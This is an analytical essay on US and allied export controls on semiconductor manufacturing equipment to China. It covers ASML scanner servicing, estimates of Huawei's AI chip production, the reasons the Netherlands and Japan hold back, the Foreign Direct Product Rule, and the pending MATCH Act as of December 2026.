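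Public sources only partly show how far the Dutch government has restricted servicing in China. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported in April that the US was pressing the Dutch to stop this work. In August, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government would let some licences for maintenance and spare parts for ASML's best immersion machines lapse at the end of the year. Yet in December 2025 CNAS described ASML as still actively servicing scanners in China. These accounts could both be true if the Dutch let licences lapse for some models or customers and renewed others.

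ASML is allowed to maintain machines, but not improve their overlay or raise their output by more than 1 per cent, according to Fudzilla, which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation. Chinese fabs have instead upgraded their machines by buying components abroad, shipping them to China and having third-party engineers install them. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes the installed scanners as the backbone of China's most advanced production lines, so even modest upgrades could matter.

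### Parts for China's own toolmakers

Chip toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. These components include vacuum pumps, power generators, gas-delivery units, optics and the precision stages that move the wafer. A Chinese company that wants to build an etching tool can therefore start by importing the components it finds hardest to make. It sells the tool to a Chinese fab, learns from the fab's complaints, and replaces the imported components as its own suppliers improve.

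The United States has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American parts. But McGuire notes that designers often build tools to accept modules from several vendors, and that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers. A toolmaker that loses its American pump supplier may be able to fit a Japanese pump, because allied controls do not cover ordinary components.

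Lithography depends on parts that are much harder to replace. The leading Chinese-built scanner uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses could have reached China through resale, diversion or evasion of export controls, but the route is unclear.

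China is making progress in replacing foreign tools, but from a low base. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023. McGuire judged in late 2025 that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a generation that dates from 2004. Since then, the state-backed Shanghai Aishengna has begun producing immersion scanners and aims to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). By comparison, China imported 95 DUV machines in 2025, though that figure may include older types. Chinese fabs may accept a worse machine if they fear losing access to foreign ones, as Euronext's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught US China squeeze* points out. If Aishengna's scanners depend on imported lenses, controls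 on parts may delay them more than controls on finished machines.

### Machines sold and chips estimated

ASML's sales figures are reliable. The company shipped 374 DUV machines in 2024, including 129 immersion scanners, according to its annual report. Data it gave the House committee show that 70 per cent of its immersion scanners went to China that year, up from 45 per cent in 2023 and 26 per cent in 2022. That is about 90 machines, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022 by McGuire's count. CNAS, the American Enterprise Institute and McGuire all use the 70 per cent figure, but the institute takes it from CNAS and McGuire takes it from the committee, so they do not independently confirm one another.

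The total number of machines in China is less certain. The institute refers to several hundred, while @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the industry, gives an estimate of 350 in the essay *Lithography War*.

Estimating how much these machines can print requires many more assumptions. The American Enterprise Institute starts from the rated speed of a 1980i-class scanner, at least 275 wafers an hour. If scanners ran without a break, which no real fab achieves, each would make about 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, and 90 would make 216 million. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so of these need two to four exposures each, so each wafer needs roughly 100 passes in total. Dividing 216 million by 100 gives about two million wafers a year, or more if older machines print the coarser layers. The institute's estimate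 is "several million", from what it calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis.

The same arithmetic weakens the argument, because it shows that a shortage of scanners is not what holds Huawei back. Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do an AI chip's calculating. If a wafer holds 60 dies and only 20 per cent of them work, the lowest yield the institute cites for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, each wafer gives 12 good dies. Huawei would then need about 133,000 wafers, or 13 million passes. Six scanners could do that running constantly, or a dozen running half the time. Even if Huawei needed five times as many as that dozen, it would need 60, and China bought about 90 in 2024.

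Estimates of Huawei's actual output vary widely. The table gives those that the House Select Committee on the CCP collected in 2025.

| Estimate | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei in 2025, US government | no more than 200,000 |
| Huawei in 2025, press report | equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, its best chip at the time |
| Huawei in 2025, one outside analysis | 800,000 |
| Huawei in 2026, same analysis, if memory stays scarce | about 300,000 |
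| US companies in 2025, for use in the United States | over 14 million |

The highest figure for Huawei, 800,000 chips, is weak evidence about leaked tools. Most of those chips used wafers that Taiwan's TSMC had made and China had stockpiled before US sanctions took effect, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

### What else limits output

Low yields waste wafers and raise costs. SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's. A company that could buy from TSMC would not pay that much, but Huawei cannot buy from TSMC, and the Chinese state subsidises the industry heavily. Low yields therefore make China's AI chips more expensive more than they stop China from making them.

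Memory is a tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM dies, and the analysis behind the forecast of 300,000 chips treats its supply as the bottleneck. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, plans to produce it in volume, but memory fabs also need foreign tools. Ball says China makes all its high-bandwidth memory with ASML's immersion scanners. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an abrupt end to ASML's sales or servicing would reduce production at CXMT and at YMTC, China's leading flash memory maker. A new scanner may therefore add more to China's AI chip output at CXMT than at SMIC. As of November 2025, CXMT was not on the Entity List, but the American end-use rules applied to its advanced production.

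Most of the harm from leakage lies in the future. The tools China has already bought would let it expand production quickly once it had enough memory, and a ban on new sales would leave that capacity in place. Advocates of tighter controls therefore pay close attention to servicing.

### If the servicing stopped

CNAS argues that cutting off maintenance would significantly degrade China's immersion scanners within a year. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the tools to be inoperable by then. The evidence for either timetable is thin. CNAS supports its estimate only with one expert's remark about six-monthly maintenance, and we can't tell from a missed service how fast a machine will lose accuracy. McGuire expects Chinese production to decline but sets no date.

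American companies stopped servicing their tools at advanced Chinese fabs after October 2022. This was a partial test of how the fabs cope without servicing, and by McGuire's own account they kept running, added capacity and improved their yields. He credits allied tools and maintenance. But ASML's engineers probably didn't maintain Applied Materials' deposition tools, so the fabs must have found a way to maintain or replace those tools themselves. Lithography machines are harder to keep running, and China has fewer substitutes for them. Even so, this experience is reason to doubt that production would collapse within a year.

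If a few dozen scanners are enough to make Huawei's logic dies, Chinese fabs could also keep those scanners running with parts stripped from others. Production of older chips and memory would then fall well before production of AI logic did, though a memory shortage would eventually limit AI chip production too.

@lithos_graphein thinks a service ban would help China, arguing that once ASML left, Aishengna could service the 350 scanners itself, take them apart and collect the data they generate, which even the fabs that run them cannot currently see, and would learn from this how to build its own. The argument about dismantling is not fully convincing, because Chinese engineers have had access to immersion scanners for years. Access to the data would be a bigger change. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants allied servicing of advanced fabs restricted, but it seems to share some of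 this concern, since it would let BIS license work needed to protect the integrity of controlled equipment, "such as some lithography machines".

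## Why allies hold back and how Washington presses them

China is still one of ASML's largest markets. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, puts its share of the company's sales at nearly a third in 2025, and Quell reports that ASML expects around 20 per cent in 2026. Tokyo Electron made more than 40 per cent of its sales in China in 2024. The Dutch and Japanese governments also have reasons unrelated to these sales for not copying the American rules.

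### What the sales are worth

ASML does not always lose a sale when it has to refuse a Chinese order. Dassen, its finance chief, told investors in July 2024 that its forecasts had no "specific China element", because the number of machines it sells depends on how many wafers the world needs, not on where fabs make them. Allen quotes Dassen in the CSIS paper *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* and concludes that controls have mostly moved demand for advanced tools to other countries. ASML's results for the third quarter of 2026 fit this conclusion, with record sales of €11.7 billion and more than double the profit in a year when it expected China's share to fall.

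Two parts of ASML's China business are harder to replace. Companies outside China hesitate to build fabs for older chips because they fear Chinese overcapacity, as Allen notes, so there may be no other buyer for an older scanner that ASML cannot sell to China. ASML also cannot shift its service income to other customers, because that income comes from machines already in Chinese fabs. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, puts ASML's income from installed machines at €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than a quarter of its sales. That figure is worldwide, so it is only an upper limit on the service income ASML could lose in China.

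### Retaliation

China has already shown how it can respond to controls. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* lists several measures from 2023. In May, China barred operators of key infrastructure from buying from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. In July, when Japan's tool controls took effect, it imposed licence requirements on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. In April 2026, its commerce ministry warned that it would take "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law.

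Japan has particular reason to worry about its supply of materials. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan tightened its tool controls further, and that Toyota had privately told the Japanese government it feared losing access to critical minerals. Tighter Japanese controls on etching tools could therefore hurt carmakers, which employ far more people than toolmakers do.

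Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules name China as their target, which gives both governments some diplomatic cover. A countrywide control would remove that cover, because no minister could plausibly describe a ban on sales to every fab in China as neutral. Washington's current request is therefore politically harder for the allies to accept than the 2023 product lists were, even where it affects the same machines.

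### Who decides

The Dutch government's main public objection, stated by its foreign ministry, is that each country sets its own export rules. The ministry told Politico that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given the existing rules, and said that Europe should decide its own economic future, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

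The Dutch government's record suggests that it cares about authority over export licensing for its own sake, not just as a way to protect ASML's revenue. It refused licences for EUV machines from 2019, which reduced ASML's sales. In 2024 it took over the licensing of two older scanners that the United States already restricted, which brought ASML few if any new sales.

### Japan's different bargain

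Unlike ASML, Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research. It gained an advantage over them when the United States restricted its own companies first, and Japan would give up that advantage by matching Washington's rules. American toolmakers regard matching rules as fair competition, but Japanese officials may see the request as making Japan bear the consequences of an American decision.

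Japan can also argue that it has already done a lot. *Balancing the Ledger* reports that Japan's control list concentrates on tools in which Japanese firms have a total or near monopoly, and that observers expected it to slow the expansion of Chinese fabs at 28 nanometres as well as 14. The American rules of 2022 deliberately did not restrict 28-nanometre production, so Japan's controls may go further here than the American controls they are supposed to match.

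Some Japanese companies are preparing for a divided market. One executive quoted by Allen said that his company would "develop duplicate supply chains", one for the American-led bloc and one for China's. This protects a firm's Chinese business from future American rules as well as Chinese ones.

### American chips for China

Washington asks its allies to give up sales for security, but it licenses some sales of American AI chips to China. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in November that this "doesn't add up". US officials decide case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200s, but it earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

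There is a good reason to control tools more strictly than chips, as the United States does. A scanner can print new chips for decades, whereas an AI chip is obsolete within a few years. But this does not explain why China should get H200s at all. The policy of October 2022 was meant to limit China's advanced computing, and an H200 adds to that computing as soon as it arrives. A Dutch minister would also still have to explain to voters why ASML must give up orders while an American company may apply for a licence.

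Congress may soon narrow the difference. The AI Overwatch Act, which would move through Congress with the MATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 could still be sold unless Congress objected, so Sjoerdsma's complaint would still partly hold.

### Do controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

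ASML appeals to Washington's own interest. Dassen said in October 2026 that limiting the company's sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, according to Politico as cited by Stanciuc. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated the warning in November. Dutch members of parliament made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, saying the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

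*Balancing the Ledger* sets out the economics behind this worry. Controls give the Chinese state a reason to spend more and Chinese customers a reason to avoid American suppliers. American firms then earn less, have less to spend on research, and could eventually lose the lead that made the controls possible. The paper reports $1.8 billion in direct subsidies to 190 listed Chinese chipmakers in 2022, and about $7.1 billion of state-backed investment in the memory company YMTC. It calls the idea that the United States and its allies can significantly slow China "a hypothesis—nothing more". But its evidence ends in 2023, and these sums don't show what China would have spent without controls.

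Allen argues that China would have spent heavily even without the controls. Its 2015 plan already called for Chinese-made immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the October 2022 rules. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, which the United States had not controlled. Research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

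Allen concedes part of the case. After the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Chinese leaders began to treat dependence on American chips as an emergency. In 2019, when no significant control applied to it, YMTC put more than 800 people, some of them from its suppliers, to work on removing American technology. Fear of controls therefore made Chinese companies want to replace American technology, but the 2022 rules made it harder for them to build the tools by cutting them off from American components and expertise.

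In 2023 Chinese firms still supplied only 3.2 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools by value. Allen puts their share of purchases within China at 9.6 per cent, while the research firm Bernstein estimates 15 per cent. Almost all of the Chinese firms' tools were for making older chips.

Shanghai Aishengna began producing immersion scanners in 2026, at least a year later than the 2015 plan had required. If controls had greatly accelerated Chinese lithography, China would probably have beaten a target it set before they existed. The delay is weak evidence against the strong version of ASML's claim, because governments often set targets they do not expect to meet and production so far amounts to a handful of machines. The weaker claim that a complete ban would make Chinese fabs buy bad domestic scanners, and so help their makers improve them, remains plausible.

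### Who gained when American firms withdrew?

American toolmakers' total sales in China grew, whereas the backfilling argument predicts that Dutch and Japanese firms will gain there as American firms leave. Allen finds that the three largest US toolmakers increased their revenue faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest also grew faster in China than elsewhere.

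Allen's totals do not rule out backfilling, because they combine tools that Washington restricts with tools that anyone may sell. An American firm could lose every order for advanced etching machines and still report growth from sales to fabs that make older chips. The House committee's figures on listed Chinese companies do not settle the question either, because most of the allied sales they record were ASML's. Nobody has yet published sales by type of tool before and after each control, which would settle it.

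Stockpiling also distorts the totals. The heads of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, both said in July 2024 that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were still absorbing earlier purchases. The controls therefore caused part of the boom. China's share of ASML's sales then fell to 20 per cent, as one would expect.

### How an American rule reaches a Dutch machine

If persuasion fails, Washington can apply its own law to foreign tools. The Foreign Direct Product Rule makes this possible because modern machines contain chips:

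1. ASML builds a scanner in the Netherlands, with chips inside to control its motors and sensors.
2. The fabs that made those chips used American tools, as almost every fab does.
3. A US rule can treat any listed tool that contains such a chip as subject to American jurisdiction when it is going to China.
4. ASML then needs a licence from BIS, even if nobody in the United States ever touched the scanner.
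5. If it ships without one, BIS can fine it or cut off its American supplies. ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego, so it could hardly ignore the threat.

A second route depends on a product's American content. US export controls normally don't cover a foreign product bound for China if controlled American parts make up 25 per cent or less of its value. In October 2023 BIS lowered that limit to zero for certain immersion scanners going to advanced Chinese fabs, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. Washington therefore required licences for ASML's 1970i and 1980i until the Dutch added them to their own control list in 2024. The MATCH Act takes a similar approach on a larger scale.

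In December 2024 BIS extended both routes to a much longer list of tools. It wrote a direct product rule for advanced equipment going to China, and a broader one for tools going to certain Chinese fabs on the Entity List. It removed the 25 per cent allowance for these tools if they contained American chips. But it exempted more than thirty countries that it trusted to run comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

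The rule therefore heavily affected American companies' foreign plants. KLA told investors in 2020 that it understood the controls at the time to affect tools from California, and it also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Lam Research has built its largest plant in Malaysia. Washington closed the route its own firms had legally used to avoid its controls, and left the regulation of Dutch and Japanese firms to their own governments.

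South Korea came under pressure over memory. The same package required licences for exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the direct product rule extended the requirement to memory made abroad. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's supply in fabs that use many American tools. Korean firms had to follow an American control on one of their most valuable products, while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers kept their exemption.

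### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The department can already do this, but it has mostly chosen to exempt the Netherlands and Japan.

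ASML and Tokyo Electron are the two foreign companies most directly affected. The bill would cover more DUV machines than the current rules, and its sponsors want controls to apply to all of China rather than to particular fabs.

The deadline is tight but not unrealistic. After the understanding of January 2023, Japan took 63 days to announce its list and the Netherlands took 154 to publish its first order. Both were product lists under existing law. Matching the American controls on services and on citizens working abroad would take much longer, because Japan would have to amend its export control act to restrict its citizens' work abroad. If Congress passed the bill in late December and the period began immediately, the deadline would fall in late May 2027.

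Negotiators have already softened one part of the bill. In late November Quell described it as barring ASML from servicing machines it had already sold in China. By 4 December, according to Faisal, companies would instead need American permission to service restricted tools. The practical difference depends on how readily BIS approves applications. The change could save ASML some income, but it does not address the Dutch objection about authority, because American officials would still decide whether ASML may service its own machines.

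### Would compulsion work?

An allied government that refuses to match US controls now keeps both its sales and its control over licences. Under the act, it would lose the sales either way and could keep control of the licences only by matching. A government that cares most about that control should then give in, provided it believes Washington will carry out the act's threat.

Beijing can retaliate against a government that chooses to adopt a countrywide control, so The Hague or Tokyo might prefer to let the deadline pass, be overruled, and blame Washington. The machines would stay out of China either way, but an overruled ally would have little reason to help investigate smuggling or falsified paperwork, which American officials cannot easily police in Dutch or Japanese ports.

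Supporters of compulsion can point out that persuasion has achieved little on services and named companies since 2023. They also have a reason to act quickly, because CNAS estimates, on thin evidence, that China's immersion scanners would degrade within a year without maintenance. Allen wrote in 2024 that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the strategic benefits. By that reasoning, the allies gain little by holding back because China is already trying to replace foreign tools as fast as it can.

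In the long term, wider use of the direct product rule would give Dutch and Japanese firms more reason to avoid American parts. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers were already requiring toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States. The Dutch and Japanese firms could not escape the rule soon, because to do so they would need chips from a fab without American tools. But the rule's force depends on American technology being so widely used, and each use of the rule gives companies more reason to find alternatives. CSIS's doubts about an abrupt cut-off in 2026 concern a more immediate effect, the loss of production at China's memory makers CXMT and YMTC. That is also the kind of damage most likely to provoke Beijing.

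### The Dutch response and the bill's position

Dutch cabinet members were in Washington in late June 2026 to lobby over the Match Act, their second visit in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). On 26 November, members of every party present at a parliamentary debate except the far-right PVV signed a motion calling on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). The motion states that the two countries share the same security concerns, which leaves room for a compromise.

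Sjoerdsma went further that day. According to Ma, who cites Reuters, he said that if the bill became law, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit its effects, "including considering possible countermeasures". Considering countermeasures is weaker than threatening them, and *Global Times* has an obvious interest in a quarrel between Washington and Europe. But Sjoerdsma also said he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France, and a response from the whole EU would carry more weight than a Dutch one.

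Supporters of the MATCH Act have tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for adding a group of chip export bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal names the MATCH Act as one of three bills in the group and describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

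As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. Congress still has to vote on the defence package, and the package's final wording will determine which tools the act covers and how much of the softer servicing rule remains. The Dutch cabinet announced on 4 December that it would send its own letter to Congress.
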